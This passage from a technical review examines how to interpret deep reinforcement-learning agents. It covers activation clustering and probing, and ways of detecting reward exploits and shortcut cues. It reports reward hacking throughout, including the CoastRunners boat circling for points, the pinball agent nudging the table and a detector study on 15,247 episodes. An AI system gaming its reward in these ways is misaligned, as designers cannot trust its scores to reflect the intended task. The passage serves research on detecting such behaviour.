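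Intervening on the network's activations would be a more direct test, but adding a fixed vector to the embedding is a poor way to do this in a deep Q-network. Suppose we take a state from the digging phase and add the difference between the two phases' average embeddings, so that it lands among the states with a finished tunnel. Because the output layer is linear, adding a vector d to the embedding changes the Q-value of action a by w_a · d, whatever the state. The edit can make the agent favour "left" a little more everywhere, but it cannot produce a strategy that depends on where the ball is.

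Editing an earlier layer would be better, because later layers could still combine the change with the ball's position. Researchers could also remove from the activations whatever distinguishes the two phases, measure the score, and repeat the test with random directions of equal size. If only the first edit harmed the agent's play, the distinction would matter to its choices. To show that such grouping explains why training succeeds, researchers would also have to prevent the grouping during training and find that the agent learned less well.

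### Clusters as the only input

In *Prism*, a stricter test of clusters, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7 by 7 board, divided each agent's activations into 64 clusters, and trained a new policy that receives only the cluster number. Replacing that number changed the new policy's move in 69.4 percent of 2,500 trials. Since the new policy has no other input, this shows that it responds to clusters but not that the original agent did.

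Pravetz also replaced the moves in one cluster at a time with random legal ones. This lowered the win rate from 100 to 90.6 percent for the most common cluster, which held 33 percent of the states, and to 51.8 percent for another cluster, which held only 15.4 percent. A cluster's size in a map is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Win rates in this setting need caution, though, because a policy that always chose the same action beat the same opponent 97.2 percent of the time.

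The same method failed in Breakout. Pravetz grouped frames into 64 clusters by a DQN agent's 512 activations, using about three times as many clusters as an SAMDP, and trained a policy to imitate the agent from the cluster number alone. The average reward per life fell from 9.8 to 0.5, close to the 0.3 of random play. Pravetz attributes this to frames that have similar activations but can require opposite paddle movements, depending on the ball. Clusters may therefore describe the phases of a Breakout game correctly but omit information the agent needs to return the ball. Baram and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an SAMDP offers little information about how the agent carries out each skill.

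The clusters also depended on the random seed. When Pravetz repeated the clustering of the Go activations with three seeds, the adjusted Rand index averaged only 0.21, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. Another measure, which is less sensitive to states near cluster borders, gave 0.59. An inspector who names a cluster "digging the tunnel" should check that it reappears with a different seed.

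### Recent tests of internal structure

Other recent studies come closer to the missing intervention. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with memory that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations where the agent would later walk and push boxes, rather than looking for clusters. Probes that received the board instead of the activations did much worse, so the activations contained information that was not easy to read from the board. When the team edited the activations to represent a different plan, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

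Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested for skills directly in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. Their networks learned to predict the actions of agents that visit coloured locations in a given order. Probes could decode the current subgoal from the activations, although the training data contained no subgoal labels. The team then trained one small edit to the activations for each subgoal. Applying these edits in the right order made the network complete sequences that were longer than those in training and ordered in new ways. The edits worked best in the middle of the network, even though probes could still decode the subgoal near the end. That fits the argument against editing the last hidden layer of a deep Q-network, though the networks in this study were not Q-networks.

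Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found that the memory states of trained agents settle into loops when the agents repeat a task. When they disturbed the memory or the game, the agents returned to the same loop, while in untrained networks small disturbances grew. The DQN studies lack this comparison with untrained networks. As Li and colleagues point out, the loops depend partly on the task, because each repetition feeds the network a similar series of observations.

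By contrast, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, infer internal structure without looking inside the network. They recorded 5,000 states of a simulated running robot and clustered them by posture and speed. In nine of the ten clusters, the next step was predictable more than 70 percent of the time, and the clusters followed one another in two cycles of movement. Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy has internally acquired these phases. But any controller that moved the body the same way would produce the same clusters, so the result describes the gait without showing how the network represents it.

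A description can be useful even if it doesn't reveal how the network works. In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) apply a close relative of the SAMDP to robots. They cluster short windows of a robot's internal activations, connect the clusters by transition probabilities and add success and failure as final outcomes. They can also draw a tree in which the same behaviour appears separately for each sequence of events that led to it. In Breakout, such a tree could distinguish the ball's first visit to the tunnel from its third.

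Bauer and colleagues asked 18 people to study 60 recordings of each of three robot tasks and choose which new demonstrations would help the robot most. The team had already retrained the robot with each option, so they knew which choices were good. Sixteen participants preferred the graph to a video browser, and they rated their effort 38 percent lower with it. Their choices were about equally good with either tool.

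## Detecting strategies that score without doing the task

Describing a strategy clearly doesn't establish whether the designers wanted it. A reward exploit is behaviour that earns the programmed reward without doing what the designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

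### Exploits, surprises and incompetence

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define reward hacking in terms of the programmed reward, R, and the intended reward, R*, which the agent never observes. A change of policy is reward hacking if it raises the expected return under R and lowers it under R*.

An incompetent agent does badly under both. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes a Breakout agent that lost the ball and then kept pressing "right", with its paddle already half hidden at the edge of the screen. The screen stopped changing, so the Q-values did too, and the agent gained nothing by stalling until a random action launched a new ball, which was the only way to restart play.

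A legitimate surprising strategy raises both the score and performance on the intended task. The tunnel in Breakout is legitimate if the designers wanted a high score. If they wanted an agent that practises returning the ball, it is an exploit, because the ball stays above the wall and the paddle has little to do. The network's weights would be the same in either case. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, a surprising and pivotal move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to separate the good solutions from the bad.

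Exploits are possible under almost any imperfect reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two reward functions unhackable if raising the return under one never lowers the return under the other. If an agent can use any policy, including stochastic ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This result doesn't establish whether training will find an exploit.

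### A loop that beats the finish line

Suppose a racing game offers two plans. The boat can circle through a loop that pays 1 every ten decisions, or it can finish the race, which pays 5 after twenty decisions and ends the game. The designers want it to finish. The loop is worth

γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰),

and finishing is worth 5γ²⁰.

| | Loop forever | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 9.46 | 4.09 |
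| γ = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| γ = 0.9, rewards clipped to 1 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

With these rewards and no clipping, finishing is the better plan only if γ lies between about 0.88 and 0.97. Above that range, the loop's later rewards add up to more than finishing is worth, and below it, the finish is too far away. At γ = 0.99, the reward for finishing would have to exceed 11.6. With clipping, raising that reward would not help.

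If a network has learned accurate values with γ = 0.99 and the boat is looping, V(s) rises from 9.55 just after a reward to 10.46 at the decision that collects the next one, then drops back. A good player produces the same sawtooth in a game with regular rewards. An accurate Q-function assigns the exploit a high value because the exploit earns a high programmed reward, so the plot alone doesn't reveal the problem.

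Plotting all the Q-values may not reveal the rejected plan either. Each Q-value estimates the return from taking one action and then the highest-rated action at every later step, which here means looping. If the boat can take one step towards the finish and one step back, it only delays the loop's rewards by two decisions, so the Q-value for heading to the finish is 0.99² × 9.46 = 9.27. The value of 4.09 appears only where the boat can no longer turn back.

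A designer who knows the game can still spot a possible exploit in the trace. Finishing gives a reward of 5, so no state on the intended route can be worth more than 5. A value near 10 could mean that the agent has found an exploit or that the network is overestimating. Adding up the rewards that follow would distinguish the two, since only an exploit would produce the predicted return.

A t-SNE map of the looping agent would show little variety. Two hours of play at 15 decisions a second would contain 10,800 laps of the same ten states. If the laps were identical, each state's nearest neighbours would be exact copies of it, and the map could show ten tight clumps. If the laps varied a little, perhaps because other boats passed by, the dots might form a ring. V(s) would vary little around the ring, and colouring the dots by time would show states from the whole recording in every part of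 it. The map would contain few or no states near the finish line.

Repetition alone isn't evidence of an exploit. The Breakout agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied kept returning to the same states when few bricks were left, but it was stuck and scored nothing. Colouring the map by reward would distinguish an exploit from this kind of failure. An exploit that occurs only rarely in a recording is harder to spot, since t-SNE tends to place outliers close to other points.

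### Three cases from games

Zahavy and colleagues found a separate cluster on their t-SNE map of Breakout, made up of states in which the ball had passed through a tunnel that the agent had not finished digging. A bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the old console, had let the ball through. The network gave these states high values, similar to those of the other tunnel clusters.

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a discovery by the methods in this report, because the map led people to a group of states that the game's rules don't allow. It is unclear whether they already knew about the bug, or whether the agent exploited it. A ball above the wall scores quickly however it got there, so an accurate network would predict high values for these states. To show that the agent exploited the bug, one would have to find that it aims at unfinished tunnels more often than it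 would with the bug fixed.

Zahavy and colleagues take the separate cluster as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics and not only its pixels. But a ball above a wall with no open tunnel also looks different from the usual screens, and that difference alone might be enough to separate the states.

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a deep Q-network that played Atari Video Pinball better than people do. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the pixels of its input. The method works backwards from the output, and each unit passes its share, called its relevance, to the units below in proportion to their contributions. For example, if two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. The relevances of the pixels form a heatmap over the screen.

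Late in training, the heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring parts of the table and left out the flippers. The team then looked at the games that produced these heatmaps and found that the agent never used the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty. First it sent the ball four times through a pipe at the top right, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to a pipe on the left and bounced it through indefinitely, scoring each time.

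By this account, researchers found the strategy by inspecting heatmaps rather than value traces or a t-SNE map. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that an observer with heatmaps can see from a single game that the agent ignores the flippers, while an observer without heatmaps would have to watch many more games. They did not test this with observers. Counting button presses would also have shown that the agent never used the flippers.

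Whether the strategy is an exploit again depends on the purpose. The team writes that neither the nudging nor the Breakout tunnel is cheating from the agent's point of view, and that both are fine in an Atari game. On a real table, the same nudges would probably trigger a tilt, so an agent trained this way would have learned the wrong skill for controlling real pinball machines, despite its excellent score.

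**The CoastRunners boat.** The worked example resembles a real case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect success in the race and had put the game in an internal benchmark. Its agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

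OpenAI describes the exploit from the boat's behaviour, without value estimates or a map of states. Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem. The score was also a clue, because it was higher than a player could reach by completing the course normally. A value estimate of 10 in a race with a reward of 5 is the same kind of warning.

### Generating states with extreme values

A suspicious state can take a long time to turn up in a recording, so in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal search for such states directly. They first train a second network, the generator, on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress each screen into a code of 100 numbers and rebuild the screen from that code. Training gives extra weight to pixels that affect the agent's choice, since the generator would otherwise leave out details as small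 as the ball in Pong. Training also penalises rebuilt screens that change the agent's outputs.

The team then adjusts the code step by step until the generated screen has the property they want. They can look for screens with a large gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, as in the Name This Game and Kung-Fu Master scenes, screens where every action has a high Q-value, or screens where even the best action has a low one. Another term in the search objective keeps the code close to those of real screens. Without the generator, the same search produced meaningless images.

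To check the generator, the team let agents play from its rebuilt screens instead of the real ones. The Pong agent's average score stayed at 14, but the Q*bert agent's fell from 64 to 31. So in some games, the rebuilt screens lack details the agent depends on.

In Seaquest, the team generated screens that maximised the Q-value of each action in turn. Many showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, when the only sensible action is to go up, but such screens appeared for every other action too. The team suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, so they ran the game several times and found that it died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions with enemies. They acknowledge that someone could have seen this in the 10,000 frames, but reviewing a handful of generated screens took much less time.

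A second test used an actor-critic agent driving a simulated car. During training, pedestrians crossed the road only when it was safe. The team generated scenes in which the agent's estimated return was low. These included other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When the team moved the agent to a version of the simulation where pedestrians walked into the road while looking at their phones, the agent ran them over.

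Missing scenes are weak evidence on their own. The generator was trained on the agent's own driving, which presumably included few near-collisions with pedestrians, so it may have been unable to produce one. The second simulation provided stronger evidence.

Both findings are failures of competence or gaps in training, and neither earned the agent extra reward. The method could still help find exploits. In the racing example, a search for high-value states should lead to the loop if the agent was already looping when the team recorded the frames. Sorting the recorded states by V(s) and watching the clips around the highest ones should also find it, and this is simpler and shows only states that occurred. Generated states have an advantage when the recording is short or the situation is rare. Neither approach reliably reveals an exploit that the agent has not yet discovered.

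### Automated detectors

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to find exploits without a person watching. They collected 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Breakout and Pong, and five learning algorithms, including DQN. Six detectors then searched the episodes for different warning signs:

- an unusual ratio of programmed reward to a measure of the true objective
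- a falling correlation between these two quantities
- odd statistical patterns in the rewards
- unusual sequences of actions
- scores far outside the normal range
- interference with the code that computes the reward

None of the six uses value estimates or embeddings, so the study provides no evidence about how well Q-values reveal exploits.

Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and classed 21.3 percent as reward hacking. On this set, the combined detectors had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent. At those rates, they would catch about 375 of the 459 exploits and raise about 103 false alarms. For the other 13,091 episodes, the team labelled an episode as an exploit when at least three detectors agreed. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that testing the detectors against these labels would be circular, and they calculate accuracy only from the expert labels.

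The two detectors that compare the programmed reward with the true objective contributed the most. Removing either one lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any other lowered it by at most 0.013. These two detectors use the true objective, which a Q-network lacks. Shihab and colleagues had to get it from a panel of five experts, who agreed on an objective for each environment over three rounds of discussion. The team points out that the approach is of limited use where people disagree about the objective.

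### Values learned before the exploit

Value estimates can help detect an exploit if the network learned them from data that did not contain it. Opryshko and colleagues first train a Double DQN on exploit-free data, which for their grid-based games come from a safe version of each game with the exploit removed. The agent then enters the full game. Whenever a reward differs clearly from the prediction of a learned reward model, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both policies with the reward model and Q-values the agent had before the experience, and discards the experience if it leads to a lower score.

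In one game, the agent's task is to move a box upwards. The full version adds a cell at the bottom that gives a reward of 5, which the agent can collect repeatedly by moving the box down. An ordinary Double DQN learned to do this. The screened agent rejected those experiences and did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In another version, collecting the 5 doesn't interfere with moving the box up, and the method accepted every experience. The method therefore distinguished an exploit from a harmless source of extra reward, at least in this small game.

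The results were similar in three other grid games and three simulated control tasks, each with ten random seeds. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimated score of each policy is within ε of its true intended return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε. They can't guarantee that ε is small, and they gave the method considerable help. In a game where stepping on a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, they supplied a model of the game without the illusion.

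In this method, the designers express what they want through their choice of the first data set. An inspector could do something similar by keeping a copy of the network from before the suspicious behaviour began. A copy trained on a version of the boat race without targets in the loop would assign a higher value to finishing than to looping, so the two networks would rank actions differently where the looping boat turns off the course. The older network's values may be unreliable in states that weren't in its training, so a disagreement doesn't prove there is an exploit, but it is a reason to watch the game.

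*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers a way to measure how much such inspection helps. It builds known exploits into text-based games for language models, so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent used one. Researchers could do the same with Atari games, train some networks with the planted exploit and some without, and ask people to tell the two kinds of network apart. One group would see only videos, and another would also get value traces and t-SNE maps. None of the game studies above made this comparison.

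## Detecting cues that stand in for the goal

An agent uses a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts reward in training only because the cue is correlated with the goal. Reward exploits often show up as strange behaviour, but an agent using a shortcut behaves as its designers wanted until the correlation breaks.

### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a toy network for Pong can move its paddle up or down. Let x₁ be the height of the ball and x₂ the height of the opponent's paddle, both measured from the agent's own paddle. The Q-values are

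Q(s, up) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and Q(s, down) = −Q(s, up).

If the opponent always stays level with the ball, then x₁ = x₂ and Q(s, up) = (w₁ + w₂)x₁. Recordings of ordinary play therefore reveal the sum of the two weights, but not how much of it belongs to the ball. Three networks with the same sum illustrate this:

| Network | w₁ (ball) | w₂ (opponent) | Q(s, up), both at 0.5 | Q(s, up), ball at 0.5, opponent at −0.5 |
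|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

In ordinary play, all three have the same Q-values, take the same actions and earn the same score, so a longer recording won't distinguish them. Their hidden layers may not differ either. A hidden unit that gives the two cues weights u₁ and u₂ has a response in ordinary play that depends only on u₁ + u₂, so networks that use different cues can have identical embeddings and identical t-SNE maps.

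The last column separates the cues. Network A moves up towards the ball, B moves down and misses it, and C gives both actions the same Q-value. The state value V(s), the larger of the two Q-values, is still 0.4 for both A and B, so a trace of V(s) alone would not reveal B's mistake even with the cues separated.

Training doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so weights with equal inputs change by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.1 and 0.3 and training raises their sum to 0.8, they end at 0.3 and 0.5. The difference between them comes entirely from the random starting weights, so two training runs can weight the cues differently.

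### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the real game, the height of the opponent's paddle almost perfectly matches the height of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the two. The opponent's paddle height thus accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation in the ball's height. If the ball's height is spread evenly over 156 pixels, an estimate based on the opponent's paddle is typically off by about 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so following the opponent is usually good enough to hit the ball.

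The team discovered the shortcut in an agent they had designed to be readable. Their SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) list the objects on the screen, compute relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The team then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. They suggest that the paddle may be a more reliable cue than the ball, because the ball flickers.

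To check this, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. SCoBots and conventional deep networks, both trained with PPO, dropped to about the level of random play. DQN agents, which were tested only in an appendix, showed similar drops. One DQN agent easily beat the opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

An agent can win without seeing its opponent. When researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects before training, the agents learned to play both the normal game and the version where the opponent is hidden.

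Hiding the opponent also gives the network a screen unlike any in its training. A second version of the game avoids this by keeping every object visible and stopping the opponent after it returns the ball. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain how to build it. They have no access to the game's source code, so they change the game's memory while it runs. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, their program resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which it last hit the ball.

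In this "lazy enemy" version, PPO agents trained on the normal game scored −12.6, compared with 16.0 in the normal game. PPO agents trained on the lazy version scored 18.1, so the change did not make the game too hard to learn.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with more algorithms, all trained on the normal game:

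| Agent | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN (a DQN variant) | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN (a DQN variant) | 19 | −18 |
| C51 (predicts the distribution of returns) | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA (actor-critic, with a more complex network) | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA lost only three points, so the shortcut is not inevitable. But it was a weaker player than DQN or PPO to begin with, and the comparison doesn't show whether the network or the training method caused the smaller drop.

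### Why the saliency maps looked reassuring

A saliency map marks the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive. Zahavy and colleagues make theirs by calculating how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's value prediction, and laying the result over the game screen. Unlike a value trace, such a map would distinguish network A from network B in the toy example, because the sensitivity to each cue is its weight.

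A map shows where an output is sensitive, but not how the network uses what is there. In the real game, the maps for both PPO and DQN agents marked the ball and both paddles. The network might, for example, use the ball's horizontal position to time its movement and the opponent's paddle to choose the height, and the map would mark both. An observer could reasonably conclude from the maps that the agent tracked the ball and aimed it past the opponent, but the tests with a hidden or lazy opponent contradict this, at least as an account of how the agent finds the ball.

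Some attribution methods can't distinguish even the toy networks. Shapley values divide an output among the input features by averaging how much each one adds to different combinations of the others. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) apply them to Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C (another actor-critic method). They warn that masking features can create unfamiliar inputs and unreliable attributions, so their method instead averages over states the agent might visit that share the known features.

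This solves one problem but hides which of several perfectly correlated cues the network uses. In the toy example, knowing either height reveals the other, so either cue alone is enough to predict a Q-value of 0.4. If the average Q-value is 0, the method gives each cue a credit of 0.2, whether the network is A, B or C.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen criticize saliency maps more broadly in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). They reviewed how researchers used the maps to explain agents, and found that many explanations were subjective or impossible to refute. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), the review found that researchers had checked only 7 percent of their claims by experiment. Atrey and colleagues then turned such explanations into predictions about what should happen if an object in an Atari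 game changed, and used these predictions to test three types of saliency map. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining.

This criticism suggests an experiment for Breakout, where a saliency map that highlights the area around the tunnel might lead someone to conclude that the agent is aiming for it. They should test that conclusion by moving the tunnel and checking whether the agent aims for its new location.

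### The score digits in Breakout

Zahavy and colleagues used saliency maps to support their suspicion that DQN relies too heavily on the score display. When a Breakout player clears the first wall of bricks, a second one appears, and the screen looks the same as it did at the start except for the score. On the first wall, a high score always means few bricks remain, so the digits also indicate progress. But the second wall starts with a high score and a full set of bricks.

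The best agents of the time stalled at about this point, and the saliency maps highlighted the score digits. This fits the suspicion, but the agents may also have stalled because they rarely reached the second wall and had little experience there. Zahavy and colleagues proposed training an agent without the score pixels but did not do so.

Beylier and colleagues later changed the colour of the score display and the wall above it. This had no measurable effect on DQN, its variant QR-DQN, A2C or PPO, which is evidence against a strong dependence on the exact brightness of those pixels. The digits kept their shapes, so the value could still depend on the number. Writing a different score into saved screens, leaving the bricks unchanged and comparing the Q-values would test this with less computation than retraining.

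The same study found that DQN and QR-DQN clearly depended on the bricks. The team used layer-wise relevance propagation and added up the relevance of the pixels in each object. Late in training, the bricks received about 60 percent of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20 percent in A2C and PPO. In this case, an experiment confirmed what the saliency maps suggested. Changing the bricks' colour eliminated almost all of the reward for DQN and QR-DQN at some stages of training, but did not affect A2C or PPO.

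Blüml and colleagues got a different result when they made all the bricks red. Their DQN agent scored 144 with the red bricks and 123 with the original ones, a difference well within the uncertainty. The two studies used different trained agents, and these networks receive brightness rather than colour, so the effect may depend on how bright the new bricks are. One harmless colour change therefore does not show that an agent ignores the bricks' appearance.

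### Scores in simplified games

Most robustness tests make a game harder, so a lower score is difficult to interpret. Blüml and colleagues mainly simplified the games instead. Their version of HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of 33 games, and they tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. All the agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

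For comparison, the team recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. The team did not use professional players because it wanted to measure how well people adapt rather than how well experts play.

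People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, 11 of them drastically. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents did worse overall. In the raw scores, DQN lost more than half its performance in at least 12. Some of its results were:

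| Game and change | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, shields moved by 1 pixel | 4,173 | 1,314 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 | 475 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 123 | 4 |
| Boxing, player turned red | 92 | −2 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 | 19 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 | 268 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 59,269 | 50,838 |

According to Mnih and colleagues, the orange shields in Space Invaders matter little near the end of a level. Blüml and colleagues found that shifting the shields by an amount many people wouldn't notice cut a DQN's score by 89 percent, which suggests that their exact position matters a great deal at other times. Both findings can be true, because Blüml and colleagues tested a different DQN and did so over whole games.

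### Shortcuts and unfamiliar input

A score can drop for reasons other than a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys also earns points. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also removes those points. An agent that had learned only to punch would then score almost nothing, even if it recognised every object correctly. Its problem would be a reward exploit, not a misleading cue. The same may be true of Seaquest, where shooting enemies earns points and the DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied never collected more than two divers.

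With the red paddle and ball in Breakout, a network might correctly follow the ball but recognise it by its brightness, so a new colour would make it lose track. That failure would show poor adaptation to unfamiliar input, but not that the network was using another object in place of the ball.

Blüml and colleagues answer the objection about poor adaptation by comparing the agents with the human players. They argue that if people do as well or better in the changed game, the agents must be failing because they learned the wrong policy, not because the game is harder. This answers the claim that the new games are harder, but it is less effective against the claim that the input is unfamiliar, because people already know that a red ball is still a ball.

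The order of the human test also complicates the comparison. Everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so experience may explain some of the improvement. Fatigue could also have reduced scores, and the team suggests it as one reason for the lower Ms. Pac-Man scores. A second group that played the original game twice would help separate these effects.

A game can become easier for people without becoming easier for an agent to learn. In the 2024 HackAtari experiments, human scores in Kangaroo rose from 2,344 to 12,200 when the game had no dangers. PPO agents scored 0 on this safe version, even when they trained on it. Reaching the joey takes a long series of moves, and the safe version offers fewer rewards along the way.

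The Pong result is the most convincing evidence of a shortcut, because the lazy opponent separates two cues, the ball and the opponent's paddle, and the agents' failure is consistent with following the paddle. Plotting the agent's paddle position against each cue could strengthen this evidence. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle should move towards the height where it stopped, whereas one that is merely confused by the new situation should miss in no particular direction.

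Giving the agent a list of objects doesn't solve the problem by itself. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, agents that received objects instead of pixels were largely unaffected by colour changes but still did badly after most changes to the gameplay. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that knowing which object is the ball and which is the paddle doesn't remove the correlation between them.

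Hiding the misleading cue during training can help. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masked misleading areas of the screen in 12 Atari games and trained a modified DQN on recorded play. In Pong, the agent learned to follow the ball instead of the opponent. The modified DQN did better than the standard versions in all 12 games. To use this approach, the designer must already know which areas are misleading.

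### Testing one cue at a time

Value traces, t-SNE maps and saliency maps are useful for deciding which cue to test. A value that rises before anything relevant happens, a cluster that shares an odd feature, or a bright patch on the scoreboard can each suggest a hypothesis. The inspector can then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the suspected cue, the cue the agent ought to use, and the wrong action that the shortcut predicts.
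2. Choose saved states from many games in which the Q-values differ widely, so that a change of action would matter.
3. Change the suspected cue and nothing else, then restore it and change the proper cue.
4. Compare all the Q-values and the chosen action with those in the original state.
5. Let the agent play on from each version and measure the return.

For a toy network with weights of 0.3 and 0.5, raising the ball by 0.2 increases Q(s, up) by 0.06, and raising the opponent's paddle by the same amount increases it by 0.10. The inspector can recover both weights from these two edits, but not from any amount of ordinary play. A real network isn't linear, so the inspector would need to repeat the edits in many states and with several distances.

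An edit to a deep Q-network's input has to cover all four stacked images. If the paddle is moved only in the latest one, it appears to have jumped, and the network might be responding to the jump. Changing the paddle's position in the game's memory and running the game until the stack fills with new images avoids this, but the ball also moves in the meantime. To account for that, the inspector can compare the run with an unedited one from the same saved state.

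Both Q-values and actions are necessary because an edit can affect them differently. If an edit lowers every Q-value by 2, the cue affects the network's prediction but not the action it chooses. In toy network B, the action changes while V(s) stays the same. A changed action may still be harmless if the agent can correct it a moment later, so the last step measures the return.

A control edit helps to rule out a general reaction to unfamiliar screens. Beylier and colleagues compared recolouring the bricks with recolouring roughly the same number of pixels in the score display and wall. The inspector can also measure the distance between the embeddings of the edited states and those of the training states. If the distance is large and the score drops sharply, unfamiliarity remains a possible explanation.

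Beylier and colleagues carried out most of this sequence in a version of Pong with two balls, using A2C agents. Hitting or missing the second ball brought no reward, yet the saliency maps showed that the agents still responded to it. The team then gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that brought reward, but sometimes went for the other one. Swapping the colours of the balls did not change their preferences, so they were not simply following a particular colour.

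### Changing the activations

Changing the screen shows whether a cue matters. To find where the network represents that cue, researchers can change the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another and measures how the output changes. An inspector could run a Pong network on two screens that differ only in the height of the opponent's paddle, then copy one unit's activation from the second run into the first. If the Q-values shift towards those of the second screen, that unit carries information about the paddle that affects the choice.

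A simpler method is ablation, which switches units off. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting activations to zero can cause disruptions that never occur in normal operation. An alternative is to replace each activation with its average.

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ablated units in Atari agents that had the same convolutional architecture as DQN but were trained with PPO. Norton gave the convolutional layers random weights and froze them, so only the later layers learned. In Pong, these agents used between 1 and 11 of the 64 units in the next layer, and switching those units off reduced the score to −21, the worst possible. In ordinary PPO agents, all 64 units were active, so switching them off removed the entire layer, and we can learn little from the resulting score of −21 about how those agents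 work.

One Pong agent used only three units in the layer shared by its actor and critic. Norton divides them into units that distinguish between actions and units that encode the value estimate, and reports an R² of 0.993 for predicting the value, where 1 would be a perfect fit. If switching off a value-encoding unit lowered the score, that would show that the actor depends on information from the unit, but not that the value estimate itself influences the actions.

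Norton's experiments identify units that matter but don't test whether they respond to the ball or to the opponent's paddle. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a way to test this. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it matches individual units to descriptions such as "to the right of the landing pad", then changes the spacecraft's position and checks both the unit's activation and the agent's action. The same method would be easy to try on Norton's three-unit Pong agent, since moving the ball and the opponent's paddle separately would take only a few measurements per unit.

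## Whether Q-values reveal what the agent is trying to achieve

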